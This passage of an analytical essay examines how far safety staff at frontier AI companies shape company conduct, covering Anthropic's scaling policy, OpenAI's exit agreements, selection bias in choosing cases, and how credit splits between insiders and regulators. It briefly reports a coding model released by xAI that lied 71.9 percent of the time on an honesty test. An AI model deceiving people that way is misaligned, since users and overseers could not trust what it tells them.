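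Events since version 3.0 fall partly within that range. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of building an internal system that could find jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met the goal in October, almost three months early, after comparing the system with bounties run between April and September. This mildly supports Karnofsky's view that an ambitious but achievable goal can motivate people without any threat of a pause. The support is only mild because Anthropic chose the goal, already had a technical approach in mind, and judged the result itself. The company had reported meeting two other goals by April, but those were only to launch some research projects and to complete an internal report on how new data retention policies could improve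 its safeguards.

Anthropic made a much more expensive decision in November. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Dario Amodei announced on November 30 that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Nine months earlier, Anthropic had dropped the commitment that might have forced it to pause. In April it had added a sentence to the RSP clarifying that it could still pause whenever it saw fit.

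The RSP may have played some part in this. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written summary of a *Financial Times* report, says the company activated part of the policy earlier that month, shortly before its planned IPO. The timing fits, but it is weak evidence because public criticism, worried investors or competitors' conduct could have led to the same decision. A Risk Report or a recommendation from the Responsible Scaling Officer would be stronger evidence if it predated the announcement and cited the policy as a reason to hold the models back. It would also help to know whether selected customers could still buy the models, because a pause in general release costs the company much less if its most profitable sales continue.

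## Which cases get counted

We can trace the RSP's effects in some detail because Karnofsky chose to write about them. Most decisions inside AI companies are never described publicly by someone who was involved. Estimating how often engagement works, and not just whether it worked once, therefore means relying on the cases that became public, which may differ systematically from the rest. Studying each public case more carefully does not remove this selection effect.

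### Two records of the same 40 attempts

Suppose safety staff try 40 times to change something at their companies, such as by delaying a launch or adding a test, and succeed 10 times. Outsiders' conclusions depend on which attempts they hear about.

| Share that becomes known | Successes seen | Failures seen | Apparent success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 10 | 30 | 25% |
| 60% of successes, 10% of failures | 6 | 3 | 67% |
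| 10% of successes, 50% of failures | 1 | 15 | 6% |

The distortion is easiest to calculate with odds:

Apparent odds of success = true odds × (share of successes known ÷ share of failures known).

The true odds here are 1 to 3. If successes are six times as likely as failures to become known, the apparent odds are 2 to 1, and if they are only a fifth as likely, the apparent odds are 1 to 15. Secrecy that hides the same share of successes and failures doesn't bias the rate, though it leaves fewer cases to learn from. Collecting more cases doesn't remove the bias. If successes were six times as likely to become known, 4,000 attempts would still show a success rate of 67 percent.

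The formula can also be used to estimate the true success rate from the known cases. Suppose an analyst knows of six successes and three failures but can't tell which of the two filters produced them. The true success rate could then be anywhere from 25 to 91 percent, so she would know very little about how often engagement works, even with nine well-documented cases.

### What stays inside the company

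Suppose safety staff persuade executives to drop a planned release because of a flaw. The company has little reason to announce the decision, and the staff have promised to keep internal matters confidential. If the staff had lost the argument, the product would have come out, outsiders would have tested it, and somebody might have found the flaw. Confidentiality therefore tends to hide successful prevention more than failed prevention. It also hides some failures, such as when executives refuse a request for an extra test and no visible harm follows.

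OpenAI went further than ordinary confidentiality. According to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* (aysja, 2024), the company had asked departing employees since at least 2017 to promise never to criticize it. Kelsey Piper revealed the terms in Vox on May 17, 2024. In a passage quoted by Willison (2024), she wrote that the promise lasted for life and that even acknowledging the agreement violated it. Anyone who refused to sign, or who later broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned, which was likely worth millions of dollars. The threat to equity seems to have applied only to people employed after 2019, because OpenAI had previously been a pure nonprofit with no equity to give.

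Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, refused to sign away his right to criticize his former employer. He estimated that the equity he was giving up made up at least 85 percent of his family's net worth. Few people would give up that much for that right, so those who did were probably unusually worried, stubborn or both.

OpenAI backed down six days after Piper's report. It told former employees in a memo, described by NBC Los Angeles, that it had not canceled anyone's vested equity and would not. It also dropped the clause from its standard exit papers, released most former staff from it and apologized. Sam Altman said he had not known about the equity provision, in a statement quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to Anthropic, said in a court declaration that Altman had lied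 to employees about how much he knew (Fortune, 2025).

The release did not cover agreements in which OpenAI had also promised not to criticize the employee. Piper thought this exception applied to Ilya Sutskever and probably to Anthropic's leaders. If she was right, some of the people who could best explain why safety-minded staff left OpenAI still could not speak freely about it.

### How much the exit terms hid

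Most former employees stayed silent even after OpenAI released them from these terms, so the terms may not explain every silence. aysja's post suggested treating public confirmations as "canaries", so that if Bob and Joe announce that they are free to speak, Alice's silence becomes more suspicious. Piper replied in the comments that the overwhelming majority of those who received OpenAI's email had made no immediate public statement. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5 percent of released employees announce it and nobody still under the agreement does. Silence is then certain from someone who is bound and 95 percent likely from someone who is free, so Alice's silence is almost no evidence that she is still bound.

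One former employee kept quiet because OpenAI's email let him criticize the company but did not let him mention that the agreement had existed. He wrote to the personnel department for permission to talk about it.

Another, who later worked at METR, said in the comments under *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* that fear of losing money had never affected any decision. This person thought three other pressures did more to suppress criticism. Ordinary confidentiality agreements cover anything an employee saw at work, so a ban on criticism adds a restriction only when the criticism rests on public facts. Companies can retaliate informally, for instance by collaborating less on research or making life harder for a critic's friends who work there. Many researchers also want a reputation as neutral experts. OpenAI's retreat left all three pressures in place.

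The open letter that Kokotajlo and other current and former staff published the following month supports this account. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found the accusations thin. In the accompanying news coverage, Kokotajlo's only specific complaint was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. The signatories pointed out in the letter that their agreements prevented them from saying more.

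Money can also keep people cautious long after they leave. One researcher who left OpenAI in 2026 to start a company told Fortune (2026) that equity he could not yet sell was a "huge proportion" of his net worth. Current employees have more to lose. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* points out that OpenAI can dismiss most of them at will, and they would then miss future payouts.

The exit terms probably hid some failures, but fewer than their severity suggests. They still make it harder to compare different periods. In April 2025, for example, twelve former employees filed a court brief in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which they might not have dared to do two years earlier. Some of the criticism after May 2024 may therefore concern old conduct that people had only recently become free to discuss.

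### People who leave and people who stay

Dissatisfied employees are more likely to leave, and people who leave are more likely to criticize the company in public. Those who stay are more likely to think their work worthwhile, and they have a career to protect. Karnofsky's account of the RSP comes from someone who stayed. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) attributes to Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI, the widely quoted estimate that nearly half of the company's staff working on long-term risks had gone by August 2024.

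Former staff may understand a company's failings better than anyone, but they usually know little about what happened after they left. They may also have joined a competitor, as Markov did. Current staff can observe recent decisions, but they may have stayed because they already tended to trust the people making them. The most useful comparison would be between accounts of the same meeting from someone who left and someone who stayed.

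This divide is not absolute. After an Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning in September 2026, Fortune (2026) noted that more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies had signed a letter in July as concern about AI risk grew. Most of them presumably still had jobs to lose. The letter is evidence against assuming that staff who stay are content, though it doesn't show how often their employers listen to them.

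### Drama and convenient endings

News outlets report conflict more readily than routine work. The NBC Los Angeles story about the exit terms also covered the breakup of the Superalignment team and OpenAI's withdrawal of a ChatGPT voice that sounded like Scarlett Johansson. All of this happened within about a week. A reader would have learned about three embarrassments at OpenAI but not about any safety test that staff had run on schedule.

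Supporters of people who speak out also favor dramatic cases. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit, has collected six named cases and 16 anonymous reports from AI and other large technology companies. AIWI's announcement of the collection led with an insider whose testimony shaped online safety laws in the EU and Britain, and another whose reports contributed to a recall of 2 million vehicles. These achievements are real, but they don't show how many people spoke out and changed nothing.

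Even when everyone agrees on the cases, the end date can determine the verdict. In *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (1990), the political scientist Barbara Geddes gives the example of economist Albert Hirschman's study of inflation in Chile. Inflation had reached 84 percent in 1955 but was 5 percent in 1960 and 10 percent in 1961, when the study ended. Hirschman suggested that competing groups would eventually learn that inflationary demands were futile. Geddes shows that Chile's inflation over the next decade provided no evidence that they had learned this.

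The choice of end date can also bias an account of Anthropic's RSP. The policy looks like a success if the account stops with the ASL-3 safeguards of May 2025 and like a failure if it stops with version 3.0 in February 2026. An account that runs to the end of November must also cover the pause in general releases. An analyst can limit this bias by choosing the end date before looking at the evidence, or by giving the verdict at several dates. The analyst also needs to define success in advance. Otherwise, reformists can reach the verdict they prefer by counting every safeguard still running, and abolitionists can reach theirs by counting every promise withdrawn.

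### Why a list of successes can't show a cause

Suppose that in the invented example, the insider had direct access to the chief executive in 8 of the 10 successful attempts and 24 of the 30 failures. The success rate was then 25 percent both with access (8 of 32) and without it (2 of 8), so access made no difference. Someone who studied only the successes would find access in most of them and could easily conclude that access makes engagement work.

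Geddes found researchers making the same mistake about economic growth. Many scholars had studied a few fast-growing economies, usually Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico. Governments in all five had tightly controlled workers, so the scholars concluded that repressing labor helps an economy grow. Geddes scored developing countries from 1 to 4 on how far they repressed labor and compared the scores with growth from 1960 to 1982. Among East Asian countries alone, repression accounted for 56 percent of the variation in growth. In the wider sample, which included slow-growing countries, it accounted for 7 percent, and the relationship was slightly negative.

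The East Asian result is a useful warning because a researcher could have chosen those countries for an innocent reason, such as knowing the region well. But East Asia grew much faster than most other regions, so choosing by region amounted to choosing by growth. Studies of frontier AI companies may have a similar problem. If safety staff had persuaded a company to slow down a great deal, it might have fallen behind and no longer counted as a frontier company. Studies of the remaining companies would then underestimate both insiders' ability to win restraint and the risk that winning it destroys their employer's position.

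Abolitionists can make the scholars' mistake with broken promises if they look only at safety commitments that companies abandoned, find strong competition every time, and conclude that competition makes companies abandon commitments. They also need to look at commitments that companies kept under the same competition. Geddes tested a similar claim by Theda Skocpol, who had studied the French, Russian and Chinese revolutions and argued that foreign military threats help to cause revolutions. Geddes looked at Latin American countries with the social conditions Skocpol considered necessary and found seven serious military defeats with no revolution in the next 20 years. Only one defeat, Bolivia's in 1935, fitted the theory. Mexico and Nicaragua had revolutions without any such defeat.

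Geddes did not claim to have disproved either theory. Her measures were rough, and a better test might have changed the results. She also thought that studies of striking cases were ideal for working out how something happens and suggesting possible causes. David Collier and James Mahoney argue in *Insights and Pitfalls* (1996) that selection bias should worry even researchers who don't want to generalize. Process tracing avoids part of the problem, but even a convincing account of the RSP can't show that such policies usually work.

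### A list from each camp

The two camps could draw up very different lists from events that nobody disputes.

| | A reformist's list | An abolitionist's list |
|---|---|---|
| Typical cases | Anthropic's jailbreak classifiers; the spread of safety frameworks to other companies; OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse | RLHF's role in ChatGPT; the Superalignment pledge; OpenAI's exit terms; Anthropic's dropped commitment to pause |
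| What it omits | Requests that executives refused; frameworks that changed nothing; safeguards that customers or lawyers would have demanded anyway | Releases that companies quietly dropped; promises they kept; careless companies that promised nothing |

A list of broken promises is biased against companies that make promises, since only they can break them. Mistral, which got the lowest grade in the latest AI Safety Index, has fewer promises to break than Anthropic. Someone who judged companies by their broken promises might therefore prefer a company that never tried to be safe. A list of new safeguards is biased in the other direction, because it makes a company that adopts many small measures look better than one that made a single large sacrifice.

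*The OpenAI Files* (2025) is an example of a critical list. Two nonprofit watchdogs compiled it from legal documents, media coverage and insider accounts to question OpenAI's leadership and safety culture (Nolan, 2025). All three kinds of source overrepresent trouble. People don't sue over a test that went well, and reporters rarely write about one. The collection can establish that particular failures happened, but its length is weak evidence of how often OpenAI's safety staff got their way.

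### Better ways to choose cases

Analysts can choose cases by a rule that ignores the cases' outcomes. In simulations, Pluemper, Troeger and Neumayer (2019) found that some selection rules are much more reliable than others for drawing causal conclusions. For AI companies, analysts could take every major model released between two dates and ask what changes safety staff wanted and whether they got them. This would miss models that were never released, so the list should start from development plans where possible.

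Fixing the list beforehand works better for future events than for past ones, because anyone who knows the field already knows the famous past outcomes and can pick a rule that captures them. For example, someone could record today every safety goal that the companies have published for 2027 and check all of them at the end of that year. No similar list of insiders' attempts seems to exist, and outsiders could not compile one without the companies' help.

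Using every item in an existing agreement is easier, as the White House commitments study did, and it removes the analyst's bias in choosing cases. Someone who knew only about the Superalignment pledge would have guessed an average score well below the 53 percent the study found. But companies still chose which commitments to accept and what evidence to publish, and the study did not examine which promises they kept because of safety staff.

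Anonymous surveys could uncover attempts that left no public trace. A government-commissioned report, described by Perrigo (2024) in *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought*, found significant concern among workers at some leading companies. More recently, *Call on AI Companies*, a post urging companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, reported that many of the current and former insiders interviewed did not know, understand or trust their company's internal channels for raising concerns. Both show that a problem exists, but neither reports how often people who raised concerns succeeded.

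AIWI and Coventry University have designed a survey for staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. It covers barriers to speaking up and how companies assess concerns, and was still open in June 2026. Every question is optional, including the one about the respondent's employer. To catch impostors, AIWI includes questions that only real employees should be able to answer. AIWI promises to collect no metadata but says elsewhere that it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey, and nervous employees may notice the contradiction.

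The harder problem is that staff who feel ignored may be more likely to answer a survey. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company has 200 safety staff and 50 of them think managers usually ignore their objections. If 60 percent of those 50 respond but only 20 percent of the other 150 do, each group will supply 30 responses. Half the respondents will then say managers usually ignore them, when the true share is a quarter. A company could reduce this bias by letting an independent group survey a random sample and follow up with people who did not respond. Some companies may be unwilling to do this. The Information reports that when AIWI campaigned for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, one of them sent it a cease-and-desist letter.

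The wording of the question matters too, because asking about the most important time someone raised a concern will bring in the dramatic cases again. It would be better to ask about the last time they requested a safety change, what they asked for and what happened. Paul Christiano has proposed a different use of anonymity, in which companies mark certain public statements and let employees attach anonymous corrections to them. A commenter on aysja's post thought commitments to pause would be especially suitable for this. If Anthropic had marked its original commitment this way, skeptical staff could have warned the public years before the company dropped it.

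Internal records could eventually show failed requests as well as successful ones. So far, outsiders have seen such records mainly through leaks and lawsuits. Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI revealed private journal entries by Greg Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder. In *The truth Elon left out*, OpenAI accuses Musk of cherry-picking the entries and says their meaning is very different in context. Whoever is right, each side in a lawsuit has good reason to quote only what helps it.

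Companies could instead deposit the minutes of every release decision with an outside archive, which would open all of them after a fixed delay. Five years would probably be long enough for most technical secrets to lose their value. Staff might write less candid minutes if they knew outsiders would read them, and the archive wouldn't help someone deciding this year whether to join a company. The evidence would be useful sooner if the archive released a brief record of each request and its outcome, without the technical details, after a shorter delay.

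## Separating regulators' pressure from insiders'

Even a complete archive of safety requests and their outcomes would not show who deserves the credit. Executives may approve a request because safety staff argued for it while legislators were threatening a law. The staff and the legislators can then both claim credit for the result. The usual way to check such a claim is to imagine removing one cause and see what changes, but here that gives odd answers.

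### Credit that doesn't add up

Suppose, with invented numbers, that insiders alone would make a company 2 units safer, regulators alone would make it 3 units safer, and both together would make it 10 units safer. The combined effect might be larger because insiders know which tests to ask for and regulators make those tests harder to cancel. Without the insiders, the company would gain only 3 units, so their but-for effect is 10 − 3 = 7. The regulators' but-for effect is 10 − 2 = 8. The two effects add up to 15, although the company gained only 10.

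Now suppose that either group alone would have achieved the full 10. The outcome is then overdetermined, because removing either group still leaves an improvement of 10, and both but-for effects are zero. Each group's critics can truthfully say that the improvement would have happened without that group, but there would have been no improvement if neither group had acted.

The Shapley value, devised by the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, divides the total by giving each cause the average of what it adds across all the orders in which the causes could arrive. In the first example, insiders add 2 if they arrive first and 7 if they arrive second, an average of 4.5. Regulators add 3 or 8, an average of 5.5. In the second example, the first to arrive adds 10 and the second adds nothing, so each gets 5.

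With two causes there is a shortcut. Let v stand for the safety that a given set of causes would produce. Then

Interaction = v(both) − v(insiders) − v(regulators),

and each group's Shapley value is what it would achieve alone plus half the interaction.

| | Insiders alone | Regulators alone | Both | But-for effects | Interaction | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each helps the other | 2 | 3 | 10 | 7 and 8 | 5 | 4.5 and 5.5 |
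| Either is enough | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 and 0 | −10 | 5 and 5 |

*Shapley values* (Sempere, 2019) recommends this measure because but-for effects give strange results when several people contribute. A later post, *Cooperative or competitive altruism*, calls it "indisputably correct" for cases of cooperation. The measure prevents the double counting that but-for effects can cause. Suppose one charity pays for the insiders in the first example, another pays for lobbying, and both value a unit of safety at $1 million. If each spends up to the value of its own but-for effect, they will spend $15 million on $10 million worth of safety.

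But a Shapley value only divides up a total that contributors have already produced. Someone deciding what to do next needs to know what would change if she stopped and everyone else carried on, which is the but-for effect. Suppose the insiders in the first example could do 6 units of good at another organization. If they went by their Shapley value of 4.5, they would leave, and the company would fall from 10 units to 3, a loss of 7 for a gain of 6. In the second example, if they went by their Shapley value of 5, they would turn down work worth 4 units elsewhere, although the company would lose nothing if they left. The two charities don't need Shapley values either, because they can ask what would change if they both stopped, which is their joint but-for effect.

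Neither measure shows what a little more effort would achieve. A bill passes or fails as a whole, so a hundred hours of lobbying may do nothing and one more hour may get it passed. Côté and Steuwer (2022) make a related complaint in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*. They say that judging charities at the margin relies on an assumption about the size of benefits, and that this assumption is false in many contexts.

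Shapley values also require more guesswork. With two causes, an analyst needs the outcome in four scenarios (neither cause, each alone, and both), and with three causes she needs it in eight. She can observe only the scenario that happened and has to estimate the outcomes of the others.

### Frameworks first, laws later

The spread of frontier safety frameworks is a good case because most of the dates are public. Anthropic published the RSP in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024, just before a summit in Seoul. At the summit, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Signatories without a framework promised to publish one before the next summit, in France, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. The signatories also agreed to name thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable, and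 not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them, according to the law firm Freshfields.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2023 to May 2024 | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish frameworks |
| May 2024 | Sixteen companies sign the Seoul pledge |
| June 2024 | The EU enacts its AI Act |
| September 2024 | California's governor vetoes SB 1047, a strict safety bill |
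| January 2025 | Donald Trump revokes Joe Biden's executive order on AI |
| February 2025 | The Seoul deadline falls |
| August 2025 | EU duties for frontier developers begin, with a code of practice explaining how to meet them |
| September 2025 | California's governor signs SB 53 |
| December 2025 | New York's governor signs the RAISE Act |
| January 2026 | SB 53 takes effect |
| August 2026 | The EU can start to enforce its rules |
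| January 2027 | RAISE and most of Illinois's SB 315 take effect |
| January 2028 | Illinois's framework and audit requirements take effect |

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the published frameworks on nine elements, such as capability thresholds, security for model weights and conditions for halting development. The next table shows how many of the nine each original signatory's framework contained in December 2025. The list of companies with no framework comes from METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

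| When the company published | Original signatories (elements out of nine) |
|---|---|
| Before the pledge | Anthropic (9), Google DeepMind (9), OpenAI (9) |
| After the pledge | G42 (9), Meta (9), Microsoft (9), Amazon (8), xAI (6), Naver (5), Cohere (4) |
| Not by December 2025 | IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

Magic and Nvidia, which were not among the original 16, had also published frameworks. That brought the total to 12 companies by March 2025, before any law requiring a framework took effect.

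The three companies that published a framework before the pledge were the three with the strongest ties to the safety community, as a reformist would expect. DeepMind's date is weaker evidence than the other two, because companies probably spent the weeks before the summit negotiating the pledge. The pledge seems to have mattered a good deal to companies with weaker ties to the community, since 7 of the remaining 13 signatories published a framework within ten months. Meta's and Microsoft's frameworks included all nine elements. But those of Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI had no conditions for halting development, although the companies had pledged not to develop models whose risks they could not control.

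Real numbers can replace some of the invented ones. Ten of the 16 signatories published a framework, and 3 did so before the pledge. Suppose engagement without a pledge would have produced only those 3, and let x be the number of frameworks governments would have obtained without engagement. Engagement's Shapley value is then (3 + 10 − x) ÷ 2, and the pledge's is (x + 7) ÷ 2. If x is 0, engagement gets credit for 6.5 frameworks and the pledge for 3.5. If x is 6, engagement gets 3.5 and the pledge 6.5.

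Nobody knows x, and it depends on what counts as a framework. Governments without a safety community to consult might well have persuaded several companies to publish some document about safety, since companies had already signed the White House commitments. But those governments would have been much less likely to ask for thresholds of dangerous capability, because that idea came from METR and Anthropic. The figure of 3 is also a guess. More companies might have copied Anthropic without a pledge, in which case the pledge was not responsible for all 7 frameworks that followed it.

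### Restraint under the threat of law

A threatened law can change a company's behavior without passing. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, model companies that restrain themselves so that consumers won't find it worthwhile to campaign for regulation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pollution law would be worth $30 million to the neighbors of some factories, and that campaigning for it would cost them $10 million. If the factories voluntarily clean up enough to give the neighbors $20 million of the benefit, the law would bring them only $10 million more, which is no more than the campaign would cost. The neighbors don't campaign, and no law passes. If campaigning gets cheaper, the factories have to clean up more to prevent it.

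To test this, Maxwell and colleagues studied toxic chemical releases in the United States, using rising membership in conservation groups as a sign of a growing threat of regulation. They found that a greater threat led firms to cut their releases. The measure has a weakness, because members of conservation groups are also customers, neighbors and sometimes employees. Innes and Sam (2008) list several other reasons to cut pollution voluntarily, including fear of boycotts or future lawsuits, a wish for fewer inspections, and the hope of bringing about tighter standards that cost rivals more. When several of these reasons apply at once, more than one may have been enough to cause the cut by itself.

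SB 1047 may have worked in the same way. Companies wrote some of the post-Seoul frameworks while California was debating the bill or soon after its veto, and after the EU had enacted its AI Act. The bill could deserve some credit for those frameworks even though it never became law and no law required them.

In the factory example, the neighbors lose nothing if no law is passed, because the law would also have left them with $20 million after they paid for the campaign. They do lose if the factories only pretend to clean up and the neighbors can't tell. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, studied a program that made such pretense possible. The main American chemical trade association created Responsible Care in 1989, after a gas leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation.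 Members had to follow more than 100 management practices, such as setting goals for cutting waste, but the practices didn't specify how much they had to cut. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, no outsider had to check, and the association had never expelled anyone for falling short.

King and Lenox followed 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996, using federally required emissions reports. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, predicted each facility's emissions from its size and line of business, and scored the facility by how far its actual emissions exceeded the prediction. Larger and better-known firms were more likely to be members, as were firms that polluted more than others in the same business.

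Members then improved more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox compared each firm with itself over time, the difference was no longer statistically significant, but that comparison relied on the few firms that joined or left during the study. They therefore had no evidence that the program helped its members, and only tentative evidence that it slowed their improvement.

The industry as a whole improved faster after 1990. Members kept to their earlier pace, while other firms sped up. One explanation King and Lenox offer is that the program drew the attention of activists and others to the firms outside it. Lenox himself later gave most of the credit for the industry's improvement to public pressure and more efficient production, as the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reports. By then the association had replaced its codes and added a mandatory security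 program with third-party verification. King came to think that effective programs rely on pressure from activist groups or the threat of regulation, and that independent checks are also necessary, according to the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*

Frontier safety frameworks had the same weakness in 2025, at least in the United States. xAI's framework of August 2025 ruled out deploying a model that lied more than half the time on a particular test. Gallagher recounts in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that a week later the company released a coding model that lied 71.9 percent of the time. xAI said the limit did not apply because the model was for coding, and nobody outside the company could make it reconsider.

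Chemical emissions are much easier to measure than the risk of an AI catastrophe, and many of the chemical association's members had little interest in Responsible Care beyond its reputation. A company where determined insiders monitor compliance may do better than the program's members did. The study is therefore weaker evidence about Anthropic than about companies that published a framework mainly because others had.

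### Company policies become law

American states have mostly turned the companies' own frameworks into legal duties. California's SB 53 requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois took the same approach. Brookings, a think tank, observes in *What is California's AI safety law?* that much of SB 53 codifies what the major companies already claimed to do. Anthropic made the same point when it endorsed the bill.

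*Toward a Federal Framework*, by the think tank CSIS, compares nine bills, pledges and proposals and reaches a similar conclusion, that the strictest state bills failed and those that resembled industry practice passed. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely and placed duties on the companies that supply computing power. None of the newer bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan includes the shutdown requirement. California legislators added mandatory outside evaluation to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before the final version. New York legislators also removed it from RAISE after fierce opposition, but Illinois kept a requirement for annual audits.

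Legislators made some choices of their own instead of just copying what companies gave them. While states were debating these bills, Anthropic published a proposed transparency law for legislators to use. CSIS was surprised that the proposal included no security measures to protect model weights, which the state bills do include. Regulators' contribution may be larger in the details than in the general approach.

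The safety community also influenced legislators directly. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risk, co-sponsored SB 1047, and the advocacy group Encode co-sponsored both that bill and SB 53. Some of the regulatory pressure on companies therefore came from the safety community. An analyst who treats insiders and regulators as independent causes will give the community too little credit or blame.

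Suppose, in the invented example with 2, 3 and 10 units, that regulation happens only if legislators and outside advocates both work for it. Legislators alone achieve nothing, and so do advocates alone. Averaging over the six possible orders gives these shares:

| Cause | Shapley value | But-for effect |
|---|---|---|
| Insiders | 3.7 | 7 |
| Advocates | 3.2 | 8 |
| Legislators | 3.2 | 8 |

The insiders' Shapley value fell from 4.5 to 3.7 only because we divided the regulators' side into two causes. If we count insiders and advocates together as the safety community, their shares add up to about 6.8, but the company would lose all 10 units without them. A movement deciding whether to withdraw from both kinds of work should base its decision on that 10-unit loss.

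An abolitionist can accept this account and reach the opposite conclusion. If the frameworks gave legislators a comfortable alternative to SB 1047, engagement may have helped replace a stricter law with a weaker one. Gallagher, whose article draws on the work of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, complains that the laws leave companies to write the rules and judge their own compliance. But she also thinks that no law could have passed without building on the industry's approach. If she is right, the realistic alternative was no law, and engagement looks better. However, the legislature did pass SB 1047, which failed only because the governor vetoed it, so a stricter law was possible.

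### Going beyond the legal minimum

If a company does more than the law requires, the law did not force it to do the extra part. In the chemical industry, an analyst can compare a factory's emissions with a fixed limit. SB 53 makes this comparison much harder because each company writes the framework that binds it, so a company can exceed its legal minimum by promising very little.

Anthropic illustrates how hard it is to separate regulators' pressure from insiders'. Just before SB 53 took effect, the company published a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to satisfy the law. Gallagher describes it as much thinner than the RSP, with risk levels but no binding safeguards attached to them. The law therefore did not force Anthropic to keep any practices it still follows under the RSP but left out of the framework. Insiders probably account for some of these practices, though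 customers and the prospect of stricter laws could also explain some of them.

The same arrangement also meant that the attorney general could not enforce the RSP's promises. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause less than two months after SB 53 took effect. Commitments beyond its legal duties show what Anthropic was willing to do voluntarily, but also how quickly it could withdraw them.

OpenAI's case shows what can happen when a framework's duties are less clear. In February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had treated as highly capable in cybersecurity. Critics said OpenAI's own framework then required safeguards against a model acting contrary to its developers' intentions. OpenAI said the wording was ambiguous and that those safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods. Before SB 53, this would have been an argument between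 a company and its critics, but now a regulator could treat such a release as a violation. That gives insiders a stronger argument when they next ask for the safeguards, though a company can also respond by making its next framework vaguer.

### Differences between jurisdictions

A rule that applies in one place but not another might show what regulators add to insiders' pressure. The EU's code of practice asks signatories to assess the risks of weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The American state laws cover all of these except manipulation. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have all signed the code, according to METR. If European rules determined what went into the companies' published frameworks, all four frameworks should have covered manipulation by December 2025, but only Google DeepMind's did.

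This suggests that companies choose what to put in their main frameworks largely for their own reasons. The evidence is limited because the code requires signatories to send a framework to the EU's AI Office but to publish a summary only where necessary. The other three may therefore assess manipulation in documents that outsiders can't see. Mistral, which is based in France, may also have an unpublished framework.

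Comparing American states is harder still. Brookings thinks companies are unlikely to maintain different safety practices in different states, so California's law probably affects conduct everywhere. That extends the law's reach but leaves no unaffected group for comparison.

Upcoming legal changes should help separate the two pressures. California allows 15 days to report most serious incidents, while New York and Illinois will require reports within 72 hours from January 2027. If companies already report within three days before then, the new laws aren't the reason. If they start reporting faster that month, insiders' pressure probably isn't the cause. Illinois's audit requirement begins a year later and allows a similar test. A company might hire an auditor early just to prepare, so the analyst should also check whether the auditor examines only compliance, as Illinois requires, or whether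 the models are safe.

### After the January 2025 revocation

On January 20, 2025, Trump revoked Biden's October 2023 executive order, which had required developers of the largest models to tell the government about their training runs, security measures and safety tests. If federal pressure had been the main reason companies published frameworks, those that had not yet published one should have lost interest.

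Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI published frameworks in February, after the revocation, though xAI's was a draft consisting largely of placeholders. METR counted 12 companies with frameworks in March, and the total was still 12 in December. Of the 9 American companies among the original Seoul signatories, 7 ended up with a framework, compared with 3 of the 7 from other countries. The American companies therefore kept this part of the pledge more often, even though only their government had just abandoned its requirements.

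This makes it unlikely that companies kept their frameworks because of the executive order, but the test is weaker than it looks, because the order never required companies to publish one. Trump had also promised during his campaign to repeal the order, so companies had months to adjust, and they probably did much of the drafting before he returned to office. A closer test would be whether companies kept telling the government what the order had required them to report. OpenAI and Anthropic kept their agreements to let a federal institute test their models, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had made similar agreements by mid-2026, although by then renewed concern in the White House had given them another reason to do so.

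The revocation also removed only one source of official pressure. The Seoul deadline, the EU's rules and the state bills all remained, and each might have been enough to produce the February frameworks. Removing federal pressure could therefore have made almost no difference even if regulators as a group had a large effect. To credit the frameworks to insiders, we would need to know what companies would have done without any of these pressures.

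Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, a much heavier burden than publishing a framework, partly because the turn against regulation left little prospect of a law binding its rivals too. Publishing a framework is such a light burden that insiders, a pledge or a threatened law may each be enough to secure it. A promise to stop training models seems closer to the first invented example, in which insiders achieve much less without regulators than with them.

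## The pauses of July to September 2026

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of their own training, and OpenAI also held back two models. A company gives up far more by stopping training than by publishing a framework, so these decisions are a harder test of what engagement can achieve. Many of them also have public dates, so an analyst can rule out causes that came afterward.

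### The attack and the responses

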